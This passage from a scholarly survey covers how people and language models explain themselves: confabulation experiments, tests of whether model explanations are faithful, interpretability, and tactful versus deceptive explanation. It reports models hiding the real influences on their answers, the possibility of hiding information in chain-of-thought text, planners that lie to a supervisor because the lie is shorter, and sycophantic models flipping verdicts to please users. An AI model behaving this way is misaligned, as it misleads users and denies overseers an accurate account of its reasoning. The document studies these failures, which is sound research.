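Others think that understanding still depends on truth. Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), allows a person who understands a subject to have some false beliefs at its edges, but requires the central ones to be true. In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens explains how an idealised model could meet such a requirement. He argues that leaving out collisions correctly indicates that they make no difference to Boyle's law. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa argued in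 2019 that idealisations mainly make calculation and teaching easier, and that what people understand by using them is the true part.

The ideal gas example suits the defenders of truth fairly well, because physicists can put the missing facts back. Van der Waals's more complicated equation accounts for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, and at low pressures it gives almost the same answer. Elgin and Potochnik have a stronger case when nobody knows how to remove the falsehood. According to Hochstein, for example, physicists can model boiling water only by treating it as infinitely large. A defender of truth can reply that understanding still consists in knowing which features of real water the model gets right. That may be so, but a scientist could use the model successfully for years before she could say which features those are.

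Neither side would excuse Mary. If a teacher corrects the false parts of her gas model, the explanation survives because the particles still bounce off the walls. If Mary corrects her false belief, she is left with a hole in the roof and a dry night, which don't explain a wet floor. Her false belief is about the cause itself, and it makes a difference to what Bob should do. The video about stored force is a harder case, because something that increases with mass and speed, which physicists call momentum, does keep a golf ball going. An admirer of Elgin might defend the video as a first step, like the child's belief about apes. But the video is wrong about why the ball stops, and to correct that, learners will have to give up the idea that the ball would have stopped by itself.

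If a good explanation has to meet Definition 9, the definition misclassifies these explainers. The physics teacher doesn't believe that molecules have no size, so her explanation isn't subjectively truthful, while Mary's is. The teacher can meet the condition by saying that the gas behaves *as if* its molecules had no size, which she does believe. She can also warn her class that the model fails at high pressures. If she leaves out the "as if", some pupils will take the model literally and later pass it on sincerely. They won't be able to give the warning, because they don't know which part of the model is false.

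## When explainers explain themselves

If Bob doubts what Mary says about the floor, he can inspect the ceiling or the garden path, but he has no similar way to check what she says about her own reasons. She might tell him that she didn't mention the hole that morning because he already knew about it, when in fact she forgot. People tend to accept such answers because they assume that Mary can observe her own reasons directly. Psychologists have tested this assumption by secretly influencing people's decisions, asking them for their reasons, and comparing their answers with what the experimenters had done.

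### Stockings, detergents and photographs

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many such experiments, including several of their own, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, 52 passers-by at a shop took part in what looked like a consumer survey. They examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

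In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then answered some apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across several such pairs, memorising the words raised the rate of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students mostly gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

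Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked why they did something, people consult a theory about what usually causes that sort of behaviour. If the theory is right, so is the explanation, but an outsider with the same theory would have given the same answer.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this last point in 1977. They gave 128 students a job application from a woman who wanted to be a counsellor, and varied five facts about her, such as whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The students judged her in several ways and reported how much each fact had affected each judgment. Other people, who had read only a brief description of the situation, guessed the effects. Their guesses were very similar to the students' reports. Both groups were right about what affected judgments of her intelligence,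 but for the other judgments the students identified what had influenced them no better than the outsiders did.

A more extreme example comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of them, P.S., a chicken's claw that only his left hemisphere, which controls speech, could see, and a snowy scene that only his right hemisphere could see. He then pointed to a matching picture with each hand, a chicken with his right and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere gave this explanation without having seen the snowy scene that the shovel matched. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false account without realising that one has made it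 up.

People with intact brains can do something similar. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. In 354 such trials, participants noticed the swap at once only 46 times (13%). Including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something raised the figure to no more than about a quarter. In the other trials, participants explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. The explanations of real and swapped choices did not clearly differ in how emotional, specific or certain they were.

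### In defence of introspection

Several of these results show less than they seem to. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that the effects appear only when researchers compare groups, while each participant sees only one version of the situation. If position had no influence, about 25% of shoppers would have chosen the stockings on the right. So of every 40 who did, perhaps 25 would have chosen them anyway and were correct to say that position made no difference. Any of them who said the knit was better were wrong, since all the pairs were the same. But they may have thought they felt a difference, and that impression may have determined their choice.

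Ben Newell and David Shanks added in 2014 that position might have affected choices through a rule that shoppers could have reported. Someone who examines the stockings from left to right, and prefers the latest pair unless it seems worse than the one before, will often end up with the pair on the right. If she says that position played no part, she is answering a question about the layout of the table, and nobody has asked her how she compared the pairs.

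Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that it matters when and how people are asked about their thinking. People can accurately report what they are attending to while they are still attending to it, but if a psychologist asks why only after they finish, they may have to infer the answer. Asking for reasons can also change the thinking itself. When Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies in 2011, they found that people who thought aloud performed about as well as those who worked in silence, while those told to explain themselves tended to do better.

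Better questioning can also help people notice that someone has switched their choice. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment, but on some trials an interviewer first helped participants relive the moment of choosing in detail. Participants noticed 80% of the swaps after the interview, compared with 33% without it. But noticing a swap only requires remembering which face they chose, and they might remember the face and still be wrong about what attracted them to it. The original experiment has the same limitation. It shows that people can fluently justify choices they didn't make, but not that they are usually wrong about the ones they did.

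People seem to explain many of their ordinary decisions reasonably well. Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) asked participants to choose repeatedly between options that differed in several listed features. Participants' reports of how much each feature mattered agreed fairly well with what their choices implied. They could see the features and were presumably thinking about them, whereas in the stockings and detergent experiments, the researchers chose influences that nobody had any reason to think about. If Mary considered mentioning the hole and decided against it, she can probably say so. But if she forgot, she has no decision to remember and is more likely to give a reason that would have made sense.

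### Two kinds of faithfulness

Some older computer programs could explain themselves without this difficulty. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, reached its conclusions by following written rules and could display the rule it had just used. A language model has no such rule to display, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes. It computes its answer through an enormous number of numerical operations, and if a user asks for the reasons, it produces more text in the same way.

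Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, distinguish two meanings researchers have given to "faithful" when describing a model's explanation of its own answer. *Explanatory faithfulness* requires that the explanation reflect the process that led to the answer. *Causal faithfulness* also requires that the answer depend on the explanation. An explanation written after the answer can't be causally faithful, but it may still accurately describe how the model reached the answer.

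Dependence is easiest to test when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Researchers can delete or alter a step in this chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the text affected the answer, but it may not mean what it appears to mean. Siegel and colleagues mention that a model could come to use words differently from people, or even hide information in innocent-looking sentences. A reader would then misunderstand the reasoning even though every word of it affected the answer. Siegel and colleagues also expect dependence to become rarer on some tasks as more capable models solve them without writing out their reasoning.

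### Planting a hint

For several years, researchers tested whether language models' explanations were faithful much as Nisbett and Wilson had tested shoppers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues added a misleading influence to multiple-choice questions. They either suggested a wrong answer or arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). If the influence changed a model's answer, a faithful explanation should have mentioned it. The two models they tested, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, lost up to 36 percentage points of accuracy over 13 tasks. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported the answers they had nudged the models towards. Only one mentioned the influence, and the rest gave ordinary-sounding reasons for the wrong answer.

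Models that reason at length before answering did somewhat better. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave such models hints. When it used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

The test works only on a model that takes the hint, and newer models rarely do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the "vanishing signal problem". According to their own summary of the paper, Claude Opus 4 began to ignore the hints reliably, and Anthropic stopped using the measure with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is good that hints rarely sway these models' answers, but this doesn't show whether their explanations are faithful. Similarly, a shopper who always examined the stockings in random order would no longer favour the right-hand pair, but she might still be wrong about why she chose a particular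 pair.

A related test inserts a random word into a question. If the answer changes, the explanation should mention the word. In one example, researchers told Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, that four horses were pulling a carriage and asked whether it followed that the horses were scrawny. It answered that they might or might not be. When the researchers added the word "joyous" before "horses", it answered that they were not scrawny and explained that this was because they were joyous. The explanation is strange but apparently faithful, since adding the word did change the answer.

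Siegel and colleagues noticed that a model could get a perfect score on this test by repeating the entire question as its explanation, since it would never leave out the word that mattered. They therefore measured whether explanations mention a word more often when it has a larger effect on the model's answer. Llama 2 70B left out the decisive word 24% of the time on a set of common-sense questions and 29% of the time on questions like the one about the horses, so it looked more faithful on the common-sense set. But its explanations there tended to repeat everything, and the correlation between a word's effect and its appearance in the explanation was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the other set.

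### Can a reader predict the next answer?

Another approach is to measure an explanation's simulatability, which is how well an observer who has read it can predict the system's behaviour on related inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say the same about pork belly, but it said pork belly was not hard to find. The explanation was sensible and its facts were correct, but it gave the reader a false mental model of GPT-4.

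On a set of general-knowledge questions, the explanations led to correct predictions about 80% of the time. How convincing people found an explanation did not indicate whether it would lead to a correct prediction. The 80% is hard to interpret, however, because a reader might have predicted many of the answers without any explanation.

Mayne and colleagues solve this problem by having the observer predict twice, once without the explanation and once with it. They define *normalised simulatability gain* as

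(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Suppose an observer correctly predicts 70 out of 100 answers without explanations and 80 with them. The gain is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 0.33, because the explanations eliminated a third of the observer's 30 mistakes. An improvement from 88% to 98% is also ten points, but the gain would be 0.83. A gain of 1 means the explanations allow perfect prediction, and a negative gain means they make predictions worse.

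The study tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Most of the questions described a person by a few standard features and asked for a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. The second question in each pair was a real case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, except in a dataset of moral dilemmas involving a self-driving car, where the pairs worked slightly differently. Five other language models acted as observers. Each saw the first question, the tested model's answer and the second question, and predicted the tested model's second answer with and without its explanation.

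All 18 models produced explanations that helped. The table shows six of them, with accuracy averaged over the five observers.

| Model | Without explanation | With explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
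| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The smallest models explained themselves worst, but above a modest size there was no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B scored highest, though it is far smaller than GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. Letting models reason for longer made little difference. For the Qwen models, the short explanations written for users helped the observers more than the chains of thought, which were about five times as long.

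Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, since a model may give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated how well an observer could do if it knew each model's most common answer to every question. For Gemma 3 27B, the gain would be 91%, so inconsistency accounts for only a small part of the remaining errors for that model.

The gain also varied widely by topic. It was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, some models' explanations made the observers do worse than they would have with no explanation, and Gemma 3 12B scored −30%.

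### Swerving into the men

In one of the dilemmas, four men would die if the car went straight on, and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on. It explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Mayne and colleagues then swapped the men and the women. A reader of the explanation would expect the car to go straight on again, but GPT-5.2 made it swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, and neither model mentioned gender.

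This looks much like the case of the shoppers who praised the knit of the stockings. The principle is reasonable and fits the first decision, so nobody could find fault with the explanation by reading it alone. Only the second question shows that something else had an influence.

The broader results give little support to the idea that models have learned to hide prejudices. Mayne and colleagues looked for cases where all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading an explanation, and checked which features had changed between the two questions. When the task was to predict a person's income, changes in race, sex or age did not make such cases more common. For breast cancer, a change in whether the patient had received radiation therapy made them 1.8 times as likely. Models seem to describe their use of complicated medical or economic information less accurately than their use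 of someone's sex.

For the models Mayne and colleagues list, all five observers were wrong in 6% to 15% of cases. They call the explanations in these cases "highly misleading", which may be too harsh, because their definition includes explanations without which the observers would all still have been wrong. The share of explanations that misled all five observers could therefore be lower.

### An explanation borrowed from another model

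An explanation might help an observer predict a model's answers without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. In these tests, observers expected the model to change its answer too often. When the tested model kept its first answer, observers wrongly predicted a different second answer in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations, and in 12% to 20% with them. Almost any decent argument for the first answer might have reduced these errors by making that answer look more secure.

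Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the first question (for example, GPT-5 instead of Claude 4.5). They also excluded observers from the same family as the explainer. The table below shows the normalised gains for the three strongest models in each family. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much of the benefit the borrowed explanations provided.

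| Family | Own explanation | Borrowed explanation | Borrowed as a share of own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

A model's own explanation was better in every family, and the differences were statistically significant. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave, but GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently she had joined, while Claude mentioned her low salary, junior position, age and education. In the second question, the employee had been there longer and had more education. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other's.

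Still, about nine-tenths of the benefit came from things that another model could have written. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people explain their own behavior much as well-informed outsiders would, although here the models did have a small advantage over outsiders.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged self-knowledge, information that no outsider could work out from their answers. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the model that supplied the borrowed explanation was explaining its own answer, not the other model's. An outsider who had studied hundreds of GPT-5.2's decisions about employees would probably have noticed how much weight it gave to length of service, and might have explained those decisions as well as GPT-5.2 did.

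Even a real advantage may not come from looking inward. In a footnote to their summary, Mayne and colleagues caution that models may have learned facts about themselves during training, which sometimes rewards a model for knowing what it can do and how it tends to behave. Mary may know that she forgets things before breakfast because Bob has told her so for years. She can then correctly say she probably forgot about the hole without having observed herself forgetting.

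### Tests of looking inward

One way to separate introspection from self-knowledge of this kind is to give an outsider the same evidence. Felix Binder and colleagues trained one language model to predict its own behaviour in imaginary situations, and trained a second on records of the first model's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. It also adjusted its predictions after further training changed its behaviour. But this worked only on simple tasks.

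Other comparisons of the same sort have found no advantage. Siyuan Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a later study in which models judged their own "temperature", the setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they judged another model's.

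A second way is to change something inside the model that it could not have learned about in training. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as shouting. He then added the pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models he tested, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and missed it or described it wrongly in the rest. It almost never claimed to notice a thought when he had added nothing, so its correct answers were not lucky guesses.

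Lindsey also found something close to choice blindness. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually said that the word was a mistake. But if he had also added the pattern for bread to the model's activity just before the word, the model tended to accept the word as its own and offer a reason for it. The model was apparently checking the word against some trace of its earlier activity, which is a kind of introspection, but altering that trace could make it confabulate.

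*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical. It adopts the argument that a language model's explanations are unlikely to be introspective, because the model produces them by the same process as any other text and has no information about that process. The shared process doesn't support this conclusion, since a model can draw on the results of earlier computations while it writes its explanation, and Lindsey's experiments suggest that it sometimes does. The paper is more convincing when it points out that asking a model to explain its prediction can change the prediction, just as people think differently when told to explain themselves.

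Newer research examines where correct self-descriptions come from. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) calls a self-report faithful if it matches what the model does, and grounded if the report and the behaviour share an internal cause. It counts a report as introspection only if it is both. If Mary is forgetful but says so because Bob told her, her report is faithful but not grounded. In the experiments, researchers trained a model only to make decisions, not to describe itself. At one point its self-reports came to agree closely with its decisions (a correlation of 0.83). The researchers used models from before and after such changes to look for signs of a shared cause.

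*Self-Interpretability* (2025), by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues including Morris, comes closest to the experiments on people who chose between options with several features. The researchers trained GPT-4o to choose between things like flats and holidays according to randomly generated preferences, such as giving quiet a certain amount more weight than natural light. The model could not have read about these preferences, but it could still report with some accuracy how much weight it gave each feature. Further training on such reports made it more accurate, including about preferences that this training had not covered.

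### Teaching models to explain themselves better

If simulatability can measure explanations, it can also be used to reward them in training. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train models to write reasoning that lets an observer predict the models' answers to altered questions. Mayne and colleagues see this as progress on a natural next step from their own work, and note that Hase and Potts, like them, found that larger models are not necessarily more faithful.

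Training of this general kind changes the model, so a description that was correct at the start may be out of date by the end. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) examined this problem in models that learned to explain their behaviour from a fixed set of descriptions. As their behaviour drifted away from those descriptions, their explanations changed too, and ended up matching the new behaviour more closely than the descriptions they had learned from. This would be hard to explain if the models had only memorised facts about themselves.

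*Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined models' explanations of their mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended prompts. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model did not help observers predict what would change the behaviour, even when the observer was as capable as Claude Opus 4.8. Training did not consistently help. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would have changed their behaviour, but these were often wrong.

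The same Qwen3-8B had a gain of 29% in the tests by Mayne and colleagues, so the difference probably lies in the tasks. A question about an employee lists the features that could matter, and the explainer only has to identify the ones that did. An open-ended prompt has no such list, and people ask about a mistake because the usual reasons don't account for it. Humans similarly do well with features that are easy to see and badly with influences they had no reason to consider, but users most need an explanation in the second kind of case.

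### An explanation already inside the network

Researchers can record and alter every step of a language model's computation, which psychologists cannot do with a human subject. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network that has learned to handle new cases already contains an explanation of its behaviour. They call this the "ur-explanation", an ideal account of how the network gets from input to output using the internal structures it has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study those structures to try to extract this explanation.

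A neural network computes its answer in layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate results it predicts at each layer match the network's activations. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation lead to the same outputs as the network. Simulatability is a behavioural test, so an explanation could do very well on it and still describe the wrong process.

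*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features approximated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This explanation is false, although someone who believed it would correctly predict the model's answers to other sums, except perhaps the ones it gets wrong. The model had apparently learned to explain addition from people's descriptions of it, and had learned to do addition separately.

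In this case Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right that there was something inside for the words to match or fail to match. Their general argument is less convincing. It adapts an argument from the philosophy of science, that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not approximately true. By the same reasoning, neural networks successfully predict new cases, so their internal structures probably correspond to real features of the world. But Kelvin's tide predictor shows that a machine can make excellent predictions without revealing why the water rises. Even if the argument works, it concerns whether the network is accurate about the world, and Mary could have an accurate model of the plumbing without knowing why she forgot to mention it.

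The word "explanation" also has more than one sense here. In Craver's ontic sense, the computation that produced an answer explains it, just as the rain and the hole explain the wet floor. Every network contains an explanation in that sense, even one that has only memorised its answers, as does any other mechanism. The claim becomes interesting if it means that people could understand what is inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a network may rely on memorised answers or a collection of faulty rules of thumb, and that it may use "alien concepts" that people cannot grasp. They conjecture that most of what matters in a network is understandable, but offer no argument for this.

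Their definition is also too strict for ordinary self-explanations. "I expect her to leave because she joined recently" does not predict the activations in the fortieth layer, and a complete list of activations would not help the employee's manager. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right level of detail depends on what the listener wants to do. The manager needs to know whether length of service really affected the prediction. Researchers can check this by changing the length of service, or the activity that represents it, and seeing whether the answer changes. The explanation of the sum would fail this kind of check, because nothing in the traced computation corresponds to carrying the 1.

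## When suiting the listener conflicts with the truth

To explain the wet floor to Bob, Mary works out what he believes and how he will react. She can use the same knowledge to figure out what he would like to hear and which false stories he would accept. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who helped to develop model reconciliation, says in ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019) that "once I have a mental model of you, I can manipulate it".

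An explainer can suit a listener by selecting among truths, by simplifying them, or by saying something she doesn't believe. Mary selects when she tells Bob only that it rained, and he loses nothing because he already knows about the hole. But suppose Bob had tied a tarpaulin over the hole, and Mary saw that it had come loose because he tied it badly. She might still say "It rained", to spare his feelings. She believes it, and it explains the wet floor to him, so it is subjectively truthful in Shvo and colleagues' sense. Bob will probably conclude that the rain was too heavy for the tarpaulin and tie it the same way again.

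Mary simplifies if she tells Bob the rain came straight through the hole when she believes it ran along a joist and dripped onto the floor two metres away. Strictly speaking, this is insincere, like the physics teacher's talk of particles with no size. The simplification does no harm if Bob only wants to know why the floor is wet, but if he wants to put out a bucket before the next storm, he will put it in the wrong place.

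She deceives him if she says that Tom poured water all over the floor. Bob may find this easier to accept than the truth. If he already thinks Tom is careless, he has to change his beliefs less to accept the spill than to accept a rainstorm he slept through, so an explainer who ranked explanations only by their plausibility to Bob would choose the lie. In the notation used before, with "spill" for the story about Tom,

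B(Mary, Expl(Bob, spill, wet)) ∧ ¬B(Mary, spill).

Mary relies on the same beliefs about Bob here as when she explains honestly. The formula doesn't require her to believe that the story is false, so it also describes an explainer who doesn't know whether Tom spilled anything and blames him because Bob will like it.

### A doctor who may not lie

In *Empathy in Explanation*, Collins, Chandra and colleagues (2025) asked people to play a doctor who can choose which truths to tell but can't say anything false. The doctor's patients are dying of a disease with two possible causes, a virus and excessive drinking in their youth. How much is excessive varies from person to person, and only the doctor can work it out, so the patients don't know whether their drinking contributed. The doctor can tell each patient about the drinking, the virus, both or neither. Some patients are at ease with their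 past choices, while others often wonder whether drinking at college was the greatest mistake of their lives. They all have only days to live and gave up alcohol long ago, so the explanation can't help them decide anything.

Of the 125 people recruited, 25 failed a quiz about the disease. The other 100 each explained six cases and then said whether they had taken the patient's temperament into account. The researchers labelled participants "tactful" if they said they had (49%) and "candid" if they said they had not (51%). Candid participants mentioned both facts 84% of the time, and tactful ones 57%. When an insecure patient had the virus and had also drunk too much, tactful participants tended to mention only the virus.

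To model these choices, Collins and colleagues extended the scoring scheme that Chandra and colleagues had used for the walks through a town. The value of an explanation u is

V(u) = a × P(illness | u) + b × P(true causes | u) − c × regret(u).

The a term measures how well the patient can now account for his illness, and the b term measures how much probability he now gives to the real combination of causes. Regret depends on how likely he thinks it is that he would have stayed well if he had never drunk. (The published formula instead subtracts the chance that he would have fallen ill anyway. This must be a slip, because it would penalise the answer that comforts him.)

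The b term is needed because a true statement can mislead. Suppose a patient thinks there was a 20% chance that he drank too much and a 1% chance that he caught the virus. In the researchers' model, either cause alone gives a 25% chance of the disease, and both together give 50%. Once he falls ill, he should be about 96% sure that he drank too much, since he thought the virus so unlikely. If the doctor then mentions only the virus, his confidence that he drank too much should fall to 33%, because the virus is enough to account for the illness. If he had in fact done both, the doctor has made his belief about the drinking much less accurate without telling him anything false.

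Collins and colleagues fitted the full model to the answers and compared it with versions that lacked some terms. The table shows the r² for each group.

| Version of the model | Tactful | Candid |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| No regret | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| No concern for the true causes | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Neither of these | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| No concern for making the illness less surprising | 0.76 | 0.95 |

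Including regret improved the model's fit only for the tactful group, and the fitted weights show that regret mattered to them only when the patient was insecure. They also gave less weight than the candid group to leaving him with correct beliefs about the causes (2.75 against 6.66). In the model, tactful explainers care about the patient's feelings and mind less than candid ones if he draws a false conclusion.

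Participants sorted themselves into the groups after answering, so it is to be expected that regret helps predict the answers of people who said they had considered it. A repeat of the experiment with 120 people is a better check. It replaced alcohol with milk, which few people regret drinking, and the regret term raised the tactful group's r² only from 0.70 to 0.76. Collins and colleagues add that real patients may notice what a doctor avoids. A patient whose doctor seems reluctant to mention alcohol might conclude that the disease was his own fault.

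### When a lie is the shorter explanation

A planning program's objective can favor lying even if it doesn't take the listener's feelings into account. In model reconciliation, the planner searches for the fewest corrections to the listener's model that make its plan look right. Chakraborti and colleagues allowed only corrections that agree with the planner's own model. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati work out what happens without this restriction.

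In their example, a robot inside a damaged building has to photograph the swimming pool. Its supervisor, Dave, has only the original blueprint, which shows several direct routes through a door between the engine room and the pool. Rubble blocks these routes, so the robot plans to go the long way round, and Dave asks why. A true explanation has to mention at least two piles of rubble, because if Dave hears about only one, he will still think a shorter route is open. But the robot could rule out all the direct routes for Dave with one false statement, either that the door doesn't exist or that rubble blocks the doorway.

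A planner that may use false corrections as well as true ones never needs a longer explanation than an honest planner and sometimes finds a shorter one, but it has to search harder. If the two models contain 20 facts each and differ in four, an honest planner has at most 2⁴ = 16 sets of corrections to consider, while a dishonest one may have up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Chakraborti and Kambhampati remark that people, too, find it easier to tell the truth than to think of possible lies.

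They call the claim that there is no door a "lie of omission", because the robot denies part of its own model, and the claim about rubble in the doorway a "lie of commission", because the robot makes something up. In ordinary English, both are outright lies. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) is closer to the usual meaning of a lie of omission. It suggests that a minimal explanation may involve one, since it can stay short by relying on the listener's false beliefs. The robot's true explanation has this fault, because it works only while Dave doesn't know that a wall beside the pool has collapsed. When he finds out, he asks why the robot didn't come in that way.

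The robot can even deceive Dave without telling him anything. If it climbs over the rubble along the route he expects, he will have nothing to ask about. A planner whose plan no longer has to be the best one in its own model can also use the same search to justify a bad plan. Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that such lies don't happen by accident, since somebody has to program the planner to consider false corrections. The exception is misleading by omission, which even an honest planner does when it gives short explanations.

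Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked 147 people whether they would accept a similar lie. In the scenario, a member of a rescue team can send only short messages and falsely says that a door is blocked. Some participants imagined telling this lie to a human teammate, some imagined telling it to a robot, and others judged a robot that told it to a human. Many thought it acceptable, including about 60% of those with a robot teammate. When participants were told that the teammate would find out, approval disappeared except among people lying to a robot.

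Participants were even more accepting of a true explanation that wasn't the real reason. In this version, the teammate says that the two halves of the building have no connection in the upper part of the map, which is correct but played no part in choosing the route. Only 15% objected when both teammates were human, and support was about ten points higher when a robot gave the explanation. This result is worrying for anyone who wants faithful self-explanations, because participants knew the explanation was unfaithful and few objected. None of them imagined being the listener, though, and a listener might mind more.

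Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare these cases to medicine. An ancient text attributed to Hippocrates advises doctors to conceal most things from their patients, in case bad news makes them worse, but doctors and patients have become much less willing to accept this. Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie* describes research on "paternalistic" lies, which the liar assumes will benefit the other person, as when an oncologist lies without knowing the patient's wishes. Matthew Lupoli, Emma Levine and Adam Eric Greenberg found that these lies can backfire and make people suspicious of the liar's motives. A kind lie depends on the explainer's model of the listener, as an honest explanation does. If the model is wrong, the listener is denied the truth without getting anything he wanted in return.

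### Language models that agree with the user

The robot has an explicit model of the building, which its programmer can use to keep its explanations truthful. Some later planners learn which explanations work instead of using an explicit model of the listener. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) warns that these planners may end up giving whatever explanations satisfy users, even if they aren't true. Training language models on people's ratings carries a similar risk. Researchers call these models' tendency to agree with users or flatter them *sycophancy*.

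*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares seven models' independent judgments with their replies to users. In cases from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, the most common change for all seven models was from blaming the user to clearing them. When users stated an unpopular opinion, a Llama model moved from disagreement to partial agreement in 47% of cases and from partial to full agreement in 40%. GPT-5 stopped taking a side in 18% of the cases where it had disagreed and 24% of those where it had partly agreed.

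Some of these changes are more dishonest than others. A model that withholds a judgment is selecting what to say, but one that tells someone he did nothing wrong after independently judging that he did seems closer to saying something it doesn't believe. Even then, the verdicts may differ because the requests do, and the independent verdict may not be a stable belief.

Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) counted only "inappropriate agreement", in which a model endorses something it should correct or qualify. They wrote 3,298 messages from imaginary users and labelled how well founded each user's claim was. A language model graded the replies, and its judgments matched people's on about 92% of a sample.

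Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before their message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed somebody's character also raised it, even if that person wasn't the user. A long, impersonal analytical text slightly lowered it. Part of the effect therefore doesn't depend on knowing the particular listener.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students took their everyday questions to a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice with and without this history, and measured agreement by how often the advice avoided finding any fault with the person asking. Short profiles drawn from the conversations increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference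 for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. When given the conversations themselves, Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable, while GPT 5.1 still did not change significantly.

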